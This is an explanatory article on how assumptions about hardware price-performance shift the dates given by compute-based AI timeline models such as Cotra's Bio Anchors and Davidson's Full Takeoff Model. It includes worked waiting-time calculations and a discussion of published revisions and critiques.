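# How Hardware Progress Assumptions Affect Compute-Based AI Timeline Models

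## What do compute-based timeline models calculate, and where does hardware enter?

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when a developer could afford the computation to train it. Forecasters who build such models treat computation as the main bottleneck, partly because of how neural networks developed. Researchers proposed many of today's successful designs decades ago, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that these designs became competitive only with more computing power. Computation is also convenient to model because, unlike data and good ideas, it has a standard unit.

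In a compute-based timeline model, the forecaster estimates a training requirement, which is the amount of computation that would be enough to train a given kind of AI. The forecaster then projects how much computation a developer could buy for one training run in each coming year. The forecast is the year in which the affordable amount passes the required amount. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) applied this method to transformative AI (TAI), which is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Several later models extend Cotra's model, Bio Anchors, or use its training requirement.

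### The three factors

What a developer can afford is a product of three things:

**effective compute = dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain**

Hardware enters through the middle factor. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Cotra estimates that AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system whose training run was the most compute-intensive of 2019, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

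FLOP per dollar is also called price-performance. Cotra puts the cost of AlphaStar's training at around $1 million, which works out to about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Price-performance can rise because chips do more work for the same price or because the same chip gets cheaper. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study of the hardware side of Cotra's model, treats these separately. The distinction matters because prices can keep falling after chip designs stop improving, as makers can then recover their research costs over a longer period. Price-performance therefore differs from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistor counts also miss some gains, such as the one AI researchers made by moving from general-purpose processors to graphics chips. Cotra assumes that a training run uses only about a third of what its chips can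 do, so the useful price-performance is lower than the figure calculated from specification sheets.

The doubling time is the number of years it takes for price-performance to double, or equivalently for the price of a FLOP to halve. With a doubling time of two years, a dollar buys 32 times as many FLOP after a decade. A hardware ceiling is the highest price-performance that a model allows hardware to reach. If the ceiling is a million times today's level, it is about 20 doublings away, and steady two-year doublings would reach it in about 40 years. In Bio Anchors, Cotra instead uses a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then gradually levels off, and she does the same for the other two factors.

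The dollars in the identity are the developer's willingness to spend on computation for its largest training run. For AlphaStar that was the $1 million above. Cotra lets this spending grow to at most 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit based on comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. A developer that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long gets twice the FLOP. If it rents the chips, its spending includes the extra months and the identity holds as written. An analyst who counts only the purchase of chips and data centres has to add the length of the run as a fourth factor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, summarises a 2025 review of these forecasts in which John Crox did so.

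Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Cotra's main source for it was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the best image classifier of 2019 could match a well-known 2012 system with about 44 times less training computation, a halving every 16 months. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute.

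Treating better ideas as a multiplier on FLOP is a substantial assumption, because it implies that some amount of computation would have been enough to train the AI with 2020 methods and that later research only reduces that amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Bio Anchors, expected a shift in method that no such multiplier could represent. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no shift of that kind by 2026. Six years of fairly smooth progress support using a multiplier over the range they covered, but they are weaker evidence that it will hold over the many further OOM that some training requirements would take to reach. The size of the multiplier is also uncertain, because measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between an easy task and a hard one.

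Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates in OOM simply add. Take a developer that spends $1 billion at 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which buys 10^27 FLOP, and set the training requirement at 10^36 FLOP. The gap is 9 OOM. Suppose that spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each double every two years. Each then contributes about 0.15 OOM a year, effective compute grows by about 0.45 OOM a year, and the developer closes the gap in 20 years. Price-performance supplies a third of the growth, and this fraction is the hardware share. (All of this is arithmetic on round inputs chosen for illustration.)

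*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on Crox's review and Epoch AI's data, reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson expected. The same 9 OOM works out to about 9 years at the higher rate and 16 at the lower. The forecasts missed mainly because they had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, when the measured figure was nearer 200%. They were fairly close on spending and on hardware, measured in FLOP per dollar.

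### Why the training requirement is so wide

Nobody knows the training requirement, so Cotra expresses it as a probability distribution. The forecast then becomes a chance for each year:

**P(affordable by year Y) = P(training requirement ≤ effective compute affordable in year Y)**

The median arrival date is the year in which this chance reaches 50%. Cotra instead treats algorithmic progress as lowering the requirement while physical computation rises to meet it. This gives the same crossing year and lets her set a separate limit on algorithmic progress for each of her estimates.

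Those estimates are the six biological anchors, each a guess at the training requirement based on some fact about how nature produced human intelligence. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra adjusts it upwards because machine learning has needed far more data than a child does, and Epoch AI gives its final median as about 10^28. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. The other four start from the brain's processing speed. Three of these, the neural network anchors, assume a model of roughly brain scale with the proportions of present-day networks. They differ in horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Their medians are about 10^32 FLOP for short horizons (seconds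 to minutes), 3 × 10^34 for medium ones (up to several days) and 10^37 for long ones (up to decades). The genome anchor also uses a long horizon but allows the model only as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as the human genome has bytes, and its median is about 10^33. Cotra gives 5% weight to the lifetime anchor, 20% to short horizons, 10% to the genome, 30% to medium horizons, 15% to long horizons and 10% to evolution. She reserves the last 10% for the possibility that all six are too low, in which case she assumes no TAI this century.

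Much of the spread comes from horizon length alone, as her formula for the neural network anchors makes plain:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centres F on 10^16 FLOP and P, the number of parameters, on 3 × 10^14. K and α convert the parameter count into a number of training examples. Because α is about 0.8, a model ten times larger needs roughly six times as many examples (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3). H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. Cotra considers values from one second to about 10^9 seconds, and since H multiplies everything else, varying it across this range changes the requirement by nine orders of magnitude. She calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

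The evidence rules out low compute requirements more than it narrows the rest of the distribution. Cotra argues that if 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, because one had run AlphaStar for about $1 million. She therefore removes nearly all probability below 10^23 FLOP and discounts the range up to 10^27. The lifetime and evolution medians are still 13 OOM apart, which works out to almost 29 years of progress at the illustrative rate of 0.45 OOM a year.

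This is why the model produces a wide range of dates. Epoch AI's summary lists probabilities of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounds to 2050. Strictly, these are the chances that someone could afford the training run. Cotra expects them to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the early years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and to understate it in later years, when researchers will probably have found other ways to build it.

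### Hardware as an input and hardware as a product

In Bio Anchors, the forecaster specifies how FLOP per dollar will change over time before running the model, and the model's calculations don't alter that projection. Models of this kind are extrapolative. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) is another, though it derives its training requirement from the measured scaling behaviour of language models rather than from biology. Its design makes the inputs easy to swap, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the model's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with answers from participants in a forecasting tournament.

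The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Bio Anchors was little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. The complaint partly applies to any extrapolative model. If FLOP per dollar grows steadily enough, even the evolution anchor eventually becomes affordable, and nothing in the model explains why the growth should last. But FLOP per dollar is only one of three growing factors in the identity, and most of the forecasting error so far has come from one of the other two.

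Economic models calculate price-performance from other inputs. The best-documented is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson described in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson uses the same identity as above and names its factors software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent on FLOP. In his model, however, spending on chip research raises FLOP per dollar, and AI systems gradually take over some of that research. Instead of entering a doubling time, users set how much improvement a given research effort yields. The model then calculates the doubling time, which changes from year to year as effort grows. Epoch AI's GATE (2025) is also an economic model in which investment and automation drive progress.

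Davidson gives his median date as 2043 and that of Bio Anchors as 2053, even though he kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement. Hardware is only one reason for the difference. He also allows larger maximum spending, lets AI accelerate software research, and models the possibility that developers automate work sooner by using enormous amounts of computation to run their systems.

The AI Futures Model (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mixes the two approaches. In the model, AI labour speeds up software research but not chip research, and the growth of a developer's computing supply is an assumption. The training requirement is based on extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than on biology.

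| Model | Year and author | Event forecast | How hardware enters | Original headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2020, Ajeya Cotra | TAI | Given curve for FLOP per dollar, with a ceiling | 2050 |
| Direct Approach | 2023, Epoch AI | TAI | Given growth in FLOP per dollar | – |
| Full Takeoff Model | 2023, Tom Davidson | AGI | Research spending and AI labour raise FLOP per dollar | 2043 |
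| GATE | 2025, Epoch AI | Full automation | Investment and automation drive hardware progress | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model | 2025, AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding at an AI developer | Given growth in the developer's computing supply | 2032 |

The rows concern different events, so the last column can't be read as a record of shrinking timelines. Cotra defines TAI by its impact on the world. Davidson defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) by its ability to readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Full automation also requires developers to have enough chips to run AI in place of everyone now doing those tasks. The milestone in the last row requires much less, because an AI could replace a company's whole programming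 staff and still be unable to choose good research directions, let alone do the rest of the economy's work.

The models also use data from different years, which alone can affect their dates more than the differences in design. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI came out at 2030. The model's structure and the event it forecasts were unchanged, so the shift in the date measures the effect of the inputs.

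## Why does the same change in doubling time move some forecasts by years and others by months?

Forecasters who use the same model can disagree about whether its hardware inputs matter. Hadshar (2023), in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, compared Cotra's inputs with those of superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) in a 2022 tournament. One reader objected that the training requirement matters far more. Changing only that input to a value the reader found reasonable gave a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that on such a view the inputs for hardware, spending and algorithms are a "rounding error". But with Cotra's training requirement, replacing her figures for those inputs with the superforecasters' moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

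Both positions are correct, and a short formula is enough to see why.

### The waiting-time formula

Suppose the training requirement is G OOM above the effective compute that a developer can afford today. One doubling is worth log10(2), or about 0.301 OOM, so anything that doubles every d years grows by 0.301/d OOM a year. Write dS, dP and dA for the doubling times of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Their growth rates add, and the wait T is the gap divided by the total:

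**T = G / [0.301 × (1/dS + 1/dP + 1/dA)]**

When a source gives a yearly multiple instead of a doubling time, the base-10 logarithm of that multiple replaces 0.301/d. For example, growth of 1.4 times a year is 0.146 OOM a year.

The hardware share is the middle term as a fraction of the sum:

**h = (1/dP) / (1/dS + 1/dP + 1/dA)**

If the price-performance doubling time, dP, becomes 1% longer, price-performance contributes about 1% less growth. Total growth then falls by about h percent, where h is the hardware share of growth, and the wait lengthens by about the same percentage. If h is one third, the wait lengthens by about a third of a percent.

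This rule overstates the effect of large changes because hardware's share of the growth shrinks as hardware progress slows. If dP becomes m times as long, the wait is multiplied by exactly 1 / [1 − h × (1 − 1/m)]. As m grows without limit, hardware progress stops and the multiplier approaches 1/(1 − h). So if hardware supplies a third of the growth, losing all hardware progress makes the wait 50% longer, provided that spending and algorithms carry on as before.

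A change in hardware doubling time changes the forecast wait by a percentage, which amounts to many years if the wait is long. The forecast moves by only months if the wait is short or hardware's share of growth is small, and recent forecasts tend to have both features.

### Rates like those in Bio Anchors

In a case close to Cotra's, spending doubles every 2 years, price-performance every 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency every 3. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's figure for price-performance as 2.5 years and her range for algorithms as 2 to 3.5, depending on the anchor. For the spending figure, Cotra supposed that a company had spent $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and had the incentive of building a transformative model. She argued that by 2040 the company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into the whole project, with computation for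 the final run taking between a tenth and a half of the total. That suggested about $100 billion for the run, which means spending doubles roughly every two years.

This example assumes a gap of 8 OOM from the start of 2025, the distance between a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, effective compute grows by 0.371 OOM a year and the wait is 21.5 years. If it doubles every 3.5 years, growth falls to 0.337 OOM a year and the wait is 23.7 years, a delay of 2.2 years. A 40% longer doubling time therefore makes the wait 10% longer. The hardware share is 32%, so the 1% rule would have given 13%.

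If every rate stays the same but the gap shrinks to 1 OOM, the wait is 2.7 years, and the slower hardware adds just over three months (arithmetic). This is the case for Hadshar's reader, who thought the training requirement was low. The delay is shorter because the slower rate applies for much less time.

#### What a spending limit does

Spending doubles every two years only until it reaches Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP, after which it grows as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending reaches the cap after 17.3 years, at roughly $400 billion in 2020 dollars (calculated from US GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, growing by 3% a year). The figures that follow round this to 17 years.

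Growth of 3% a year is only 0.013 OOM, so from year 17 the developer depends almost entirely on cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Total growth drops from 0.371 to 0.234 OOM a year, and the hardware share rises from 32% to 52%. The wait now works out to 24.2 years if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and 28.4 years if it doubles every 3.5, so the slower doubling adds 4.2 years instead of the earlier 2.2.

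A simple way to calculate any delay of this kind is to ask how far short the developer falls on the original arrival date, and how quickly it can then make up the difference:

**delay = shortfall on the original date / growth per year after that date**

Without the limit, slower hardware progress leaves the developer 0.74 OOM short on the original date, and it catches up at 0.337 OOM a year. With the limit, the shortfall is only slightly larger, at 0.83 OOM, but the developer catches up at 0.199 OOM a year. Most of the extra delay therefore comes from slower growth at the end of the wait, even though the hardware assumption changed at the beginning.

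The limit also lengthens the worst case. If price-performance stopped improving in 2025, the wait would be 50 years with the limit, compared with 31.9 years with unlimited spending growth (arithmetic). None of these results involves a hardware ceiling, since price-performance rises by less than 3 orders of magnitude in the main example and Cotra allowed about 6.

### Recent rates

Spending and algorithms have lately grown much faster than this. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training frontier models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 2.5-fold using cloud rental prices. It used a price-performance trend of 0.14 OOM a year, or about 1.4-fold. Multiplying the 2.5-fold and 1.4-fold rates by the threefold yearly gain from algorithms in Crox's review gives 10.5-fold yearly growth in effective compute, very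 close to the 10.7 Crox reported.

Suppose the gap is 5 orders of magnitude (OOM), hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, and the other two factors grow 2.5-fold and 3-fold a year. Total growth is then 1.02 OOM a year, which closes the gap in 4.9 years. Without any hardware progress it would take 5.7 years, only about ten months longer, because hardware contributes 14% of the total growth in OOM. A 1.4-fold yearly gain is a doubling time of 2.1 years, and making that a year longer delays the forecast by about three months.

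| Example (all figures are arithmetic) | Hardware share | Wait | Wait if price-performance takes a year longer to double | Wait with no hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors-like rates, 8 OOM | 32% | 21.5 years | 23.7 years | 31.9 years |
| Same, with spending limit | 32%, then 52% | 24.2 years | 28.4 years | 50.0 years |
| Recent rates, 5 OOM | 14% | 4.9 years | 5.1 years | 5.7 years |

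Newer data would change the wait more than the hardware share. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold. With the same threefold algorithmic gain, the wait for 5 OOM falls to 4.2 years, or 4.9 without hardware progress, and the hardware share stays between 14% and 15% (arithmetic). The share could well be lower. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant called threefold too low for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the cost of reaching a level that AI has already reached. If the right figure for frontier training were tenfold, the hardware share would be 9%. But catch-up progress may not be the right measure for frontier training, which aims at levels that AI has not yet reached.

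Hardware progress can matter a lot even when current growth is fast. Losing it adds only ten months in the recent-rates example partly because the gap is small and the developer closes it before reaching any spending limit. At 2.5-fold a year, spending goes from $1 billion to $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP today, in 6.2 years. With the same rates but a gap of 8 OOM, the developer reaches that limit before closing the gap. The wait is then 8.8 years with hardware progress and 11.4 without it (arithmetic), a difference of 2.6 years.

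### One-off gains and lasting changes of rate

A forecaster who learns that chips are three times better value than expected needs to know whether this is a single jump or a sign of faster progress. A one-off gain by a factor k shortens the gap by log10(k), and so

**shift in date = log10(k) / yearly growth in OOM**

The timing of the gain doesn't matter as long as it comes before the arrival date. A threefold gain is 0.48 OOM, which works out to an arrival date 1.3 years earlier at the Bio Anchors-like rates, 2 years earlier if spending has reached its limit, and less than six months earlier at recent rates.

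Cotra's 2022 corrections to her hardware forecast were of this one-off kind. Hadshar recounts that Cotra's original reference chip had a successor two to three times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were getting about half of a chip's theoretical performance instead of a third. Together these multiply to a factor of between 6 and 13.5. That brings the forecast forward by two to three years at the Bio Anchors-like rates before any spending limit, and by nine to thirteen months at recent rates (arithmetic). None of the three corrections is a reason to expect price-performance to double faster afterwards.

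A lasting change in doubling time has a small effect at first, but the effect grows each year. If price-performance doubled every 2 years instead of every 2.5, the developer would gain an extra 0.03 OOM a year, which would take almost 16 years to add up to a single threefold gain. The current price of computation therefore matters more than a modest error in its trend for a forecast of AI within five years, but the trend is likely to matter more for a forecast of AI in the 2050s.

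One-off gains are hard to distinguish from faster growth in practice, because both make the historical trend steeper. Number formats are the clearest example. AI chips became much faster by using less precise numbers, such as 16-bit instead of 32-bit, and by adding circuits specialised for them. The 0.14 OOM trend that Cottier and colleagues used covers only 32-bit performance, and they note that including the one-time gains from newer formats would make it faster. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, originally predicted that hardware progress would slow down. He withdrew this prediction a year later, saying that progress looks faster once the estimate accounts for precision and specialised circuits. Those gains were real, but developers can't keep halving the number of bits, so the faster rate won't necessarily last.

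Suppose one-time changes improve price-performance by an extra factor of 6 over ten years, and a forecaster assumes the faster rate will continue. In the Bio Anchors-like example without a spending limit, the correct wait works out to 19.5 years, while the mistaken extrapolation gives 17.8. If the arrival date falls within those ten years, the forecast can instead be too late, because the gains may come sooner than a smooth trend implies.

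New generations of chips create a similar problem over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the computing performance buyers got per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted their spending to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the recent-rates example, a trend fitted only to the first period gives a wait of 5.6 years, and one fitted only to the second gives 4.3 years. In the Bio Anchors-like example with a spending limit, the waits are 41 and 14.5 years (arithmetic).

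### From a single wait to a range of dates

In Bio Anchors, the gap is a distribution rather than the single number used so far. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, that distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Each percentile has its own gap, and so its own wait. A late percentile has a larger gap, so the shortfall from slower hardware has more time to grow. A late percentile is also more likely to fall after spending has reached its limit, when the developer makes up any shortfall slowly.

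These are the waits for three gaps at the Bio Anchors-like rates, with the spending limit in place:

| Gap (arithmetic) | Price-performance doubles every 2.5 years | Every 3.5 years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOM | 10.8 years | 11.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 8 OOM | 24.2 years | 28.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 12 OOM | 41.4 years | 48.5 years | 7.1 years |

Slower hardware therefore widens the distribution of dates as well as shifting it later. If the three gaps stood for an early percentile, the median and a late percentile, the range from early to late would grow from about 31 years to about 37. The median alone would not show this. Cotra's dates are already spread out at the late end. Hobbhahn lists them as about 2032 for the 10th percentile, 2052 for the median and 2085 for the 75th, so the probability takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 50% and another 33 to reach 75%.

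The width of Cotra's distribution comes from the training requirement, while her growth rates are fixed. Hobbhahn objected that this makes the model overconfident, and that the rates should be distributions that change over time. If the gap is 4, 8 or 12 OOM and growth is fixed at 0.37 OOM a year, with no spending limit, dividing the gap by the growth rate gives waits of 11 to 32 years. If growth can also be 0.25 or 0.55 OOM a year, the waits range from 7 to 48 years. Most of the added width is at the late end, because dividing by a small growth rate gives a long wait.

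Using fixed rates hurt the Bio Anchors forecast. In the 8 OOM example, the wait would have been 10.7 years instead of 21.5 if algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year rather than doubled every three years. Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least, but because she used a fixed value, her dates couldn't reflect that uncertainty. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggests that with distributions for the rates, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and left more room for very early dates. That seems right, although it would have worked only if the distribution had been wide enough to include a tripling every year.

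A larger hardware share also means that knowing the hardware rate precisely would narrow the forecast more. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Moving from one end of that interval to the other changes the wait by about five months in the recent-rates example and by six years in the Bio Anchors-like example with a spending limit (own calculation). In the recent-rates example, uncertainty about spending matters more. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold for yearly cost growth, and moving across that range changes the 4.9-year wait by about ten months, as much as losing all hardware progress would.

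### Where the formula breaks down

The formula's main limitation is that it treats the three growth rates as independent. In the examples above, price-performance improves more slowly, but developers keep raising their budgets and improving their algorithms at the same rates. There are reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that the formula overstates the effect of a hardware slowdown and others that it understates it.

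Spending probably depends on how close the goal appears to be. Another reader of *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* pointed out that the superforecasters expected very little growth in spending, which would delay even a forecast with a low training requirement. But the reader added that the superforecasters would probably have predicted higher spending if they had believed in a low requirement. A forecaster who combines one group's requirement with another group's spending may end up with a set of beliefs that nobody holds.

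Slower hardware progress can also make computation cheaper in one respect. Cottier and colleagues count the cost of a training run mainly as the value its chips lose while in use, and chips lose value because better ones come out. If price-performance grows by 0.14 OOM a year, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. If growth slowed to 0.10 OOM, chips would hold their value longer, and the depreciation charge would fall from about 32% of a chip's current value per year to 23%, in effect a one-time gain by a factor of 1.4. In the recent-rates example, the slowdown adds about 2.4 months to the forecast, and the lower charge removes 1.8 of them (arithmetic). The offset hardly matters in long forecasts, because the gain happens once and the slower growth continues.

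The most important dependence is probably that of algorithmic progress on hardware. Researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so more expensive computation could slow algorithmic progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE include experiment compute among the inputs to research. If the link is strong, a lasting hardware slowdown would delay the forecast by more than hardware's share of growth suggests. The difference would be largest at recent rates, where algorithms supply almost half of the growth.

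## How far do Bio Anchors dates move when its hardware assumptions change?

In Cotra's 2020 model, if price-performance doubles every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, the median arrival date moves from 2052 to about 2058 (estimated by arithmetic). Published reruns of the model have produced much larger shifts, in one case of about 40 years. But those reruns also changed spending, algorithms or the training requirement, so isolating the effect of hardware requires a separate calculation.

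### Cotra's 2020 hardware inputs

Cotra put price-performance at 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed it would double every 2.5 years, which gives 4 × 10^17 in 2025. She set the maximum at 10^24. Steady doubling wouldn't reach that maximum until the late 2070s, so it hardly affects a median date of 2052.

The 2.5-year doubling time is a compromise between two trends, according to an explanation from Cotra that Matthew Barnett quotes in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Moore's law, which she takes to mean a doubling every one to two years, described growth reasonably well until the mid-2000s. Between about 2008 and 2018, effective FLOP per dollar took three to four years to double. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative and probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through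 more than one change of hardware technology, so she didn't want to extrapolate a ten-year slowdown over a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, was much more powerful than the V100 it replaced, which would fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

Cotra also expected some one-off gains, which Hadshar lists. Moving data around made up roughly 70–80% of a graphics chip's cost, and Cotra thought more localised memory could cut total costs by a factor of about three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could add a factor of two. The combined factor of six would cover the difference between a 3.5-year and a 2.5-year doubling time for about 23 years, or until the early 2040s (arithmetic). After that, her rate relies on new technologies such as optical computing, three-dimensional circuits or quantum computing. Cotra considered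 the forecast solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" afterwards.

Her median depends very little on those technologies. If none of them arrived and the 3.5-year trend took over once the one-off gains ran out, the median would be less than two years later (arithmetic). The speculative part of the hardware forecast mainly affects the later dates in the distribution.

Cotra acknowledged that she had put little work into these numbers. She hadn't read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and she thought talking to one could easily change her mind.

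### Changing hardware alone

Changing only the hardware inputs leaves the probability distribution over training requirements unchanged, so its 50% point stays at about 2 × 10^35 FLOP of effective compute. With Cotra's inputs, a developer can afford that amount in 2052. Under any other hardware assumption, the median date is the year in which the developer can afford it.

The dates below assume that spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of GDP, and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every three years until it has improved by 3 OOM, the limit Cotra sets for her medium-horizon anchor. Her limits for the other anchors range from 2 to 5 OOM. The calculation is an approximation because it replaces her smooth curves with sharp limits and her six anchors with a single path. It still reproduces published results fairly well. For two sets of inputs, it gives 2064 and 2088, while the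 full model gave medians of about 2065 and 2090.

| Hardware assumption, with Cotra's other 2020 inputs | Median (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years | 2049 |
| Doubling every 2.5 years (Cotra) | 2052 |
| Doubling every 3 years | 2055 |
| Doubling every 3.5 years | 2058 |
| Doubling every 4 years | 2063 |
| Doubling every 7.5 years | 2087 |
| No further progress | after 2200 |

The delay grows faster than the doubling time because spending reaches its limit in about 2042 and algorithms reach theirs in about 2055. After that, cheaper hardware accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining growth, and economic growth accounts for the rest. If algorithms could improve without limit, lengthening the doubling time from 2.5 to 3.5 years would delay the median by less than five years instead of six.

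Published sources disagree about the doubling time for spending, which is held fixed here. Hadshar lists Cotra's figure as 2.5 years and says that Cotra confirmed this reading, but also reports Cotra's argument for 2 years between 2025 and 2040. Cotra's template spreadsheet uses 2 years. The median is the same with either figure, because spending reaches 1% of GDP before 2052. Earlier dates do change, and one in the mid-2030s would move almost a year later with a 2.5-year doubling time (arithmetic).

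In Part 4 of her report, Cotra also gives an aggressive variant with a median of about 2040 and a conservative one with a median of about 2090. Barnett later put the conservative median "right at 2100" when responding to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had written that the analysis points to transformative AI this century however one runs it. Barnett said this was true only "by the slimmest of margins".

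Neither variant tests the hardware assumptions alone. Cotra's conservative variant, for example, assumes that the largest training run in 2025 costs $300 million, compared with $1 billion in her main forecast. I calculate that if only hardware progress changed, a median of 2040 would require price-performance to have a doubling time of less than a year, and a median of 2090 would require one of almost eight years.

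### The 2022 revision

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had underestimated how much computation a dollar already bought. Her corrections for newer chips, company discounts and better use of each chip together raise her 2025 figure more than ninefold, from 4 × 10^17 to about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. She left the 2.5-year doubling time unchanged because, as far as she knew, it had roughly held.

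The higher starting point moves the 2020 model's median forward by about four years, from 2052 to 2048. If the other reasons for shorter timelines are applied first, the same factor moves it by only 2.6 years (arithmetic), because the median is already near 2040, when the developer is still raising its budget quickly and total growth is faster. The correction can therefore account for between a quarter and two fifths of the ten-year move, depending on the order.

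Cotra also treated hardware as a minor reason for her shorter timelines, placing it last of seven in a list ordered roughly by importance. The first reason was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. Training methods that use less compute also looked more likely to work than they had in 2020. She had some reasons for longer timelines too, so the seven together must have shortened her timelines by more than ten years.

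Hardware comes up a second time in the fourth item on the list, where Cotra wanted to replace her fixed trends with a model in which research spending drives progress in both hardware and software. If AI products earned money before transformative AI arrived, investment would rise and price-performance might double faster than every 2.5 years. She didn't publish a separate date for this change, so we don't know how much the hardware part would move the forecast.

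### Barnett's case for slower progress

Barnett thought Cotra's doubling time was too optimistic. He cited an estimate by the research organisation Median Group that price-performance had doubled about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and pointed to a similar slowdown in the world's fastest supercomputers. He thought the main cause was the end of Dennard scaling, in which transistors used proportionally less power as they shrank. He expected a doubling time of three to four years, or longer as chips approached physical limits. He saw about a 20% chance that progress would speed up within 20 years and stay fast for another 30.

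In the table above, three to four years corresponds to medians of 2055 to 2063. Most of that range is a modest change compared with the 33 years between Cotra's median and her 75th percentile. Barnett's view matters more for her later dates. He argued that the evolution anchor becomes affordable by 2100 mainly because Cotra assumed fast hardware progress, and he noted that it remains far too expensive under her conservative assumptions.

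One reader of Barnett's post suggested that he should have measured the price of computation for large AI training runs, since that is what the model needs. Chips designed for AI, better networking and less precise number formats could make that price fall faster than the price of computing in general. The reader expected this to last perhaps ten years, since specialisation can't raise the growth rate permanently. Another reader, who had studied the hardware side of Cotra's model, added that most trend charts use the peak performance listed on specification sheets, while real training runs often wait for data to move between chips. EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, had found that the connections between chips were its bottleneck when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B. Better connections make training cheaper without changing the peak performance shown in the charts.

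The first reader's point has held up well so far. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years. That doesn't settle Barnett's argument about the long run, because some of the growth came from smaller number formats, which makers can't keep shrinking. Other measured trends vary widely. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists one earlier estimate of 2.3 years, for general-purpose processors, and another of 4.4 years. Those doubling times correspond to medians of 2051 and 2066 (our calculation).

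A third reader gave Barnett an economic argument for a long-run slowdown. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as all of world output by about 2080. Chipmakers would have to slow down long before that, and the reader estimated that a 3.5-year doubling time could stretch to about 20 years if progress had depended on ever more expensive factories. However, factories have also become more productive, so the cost of each chip has stayed fairly steady. It is unclear how much of that productivity would remain if factories stopped getting bigger, but the reader, who worked in the industry, thought the loss would be large.

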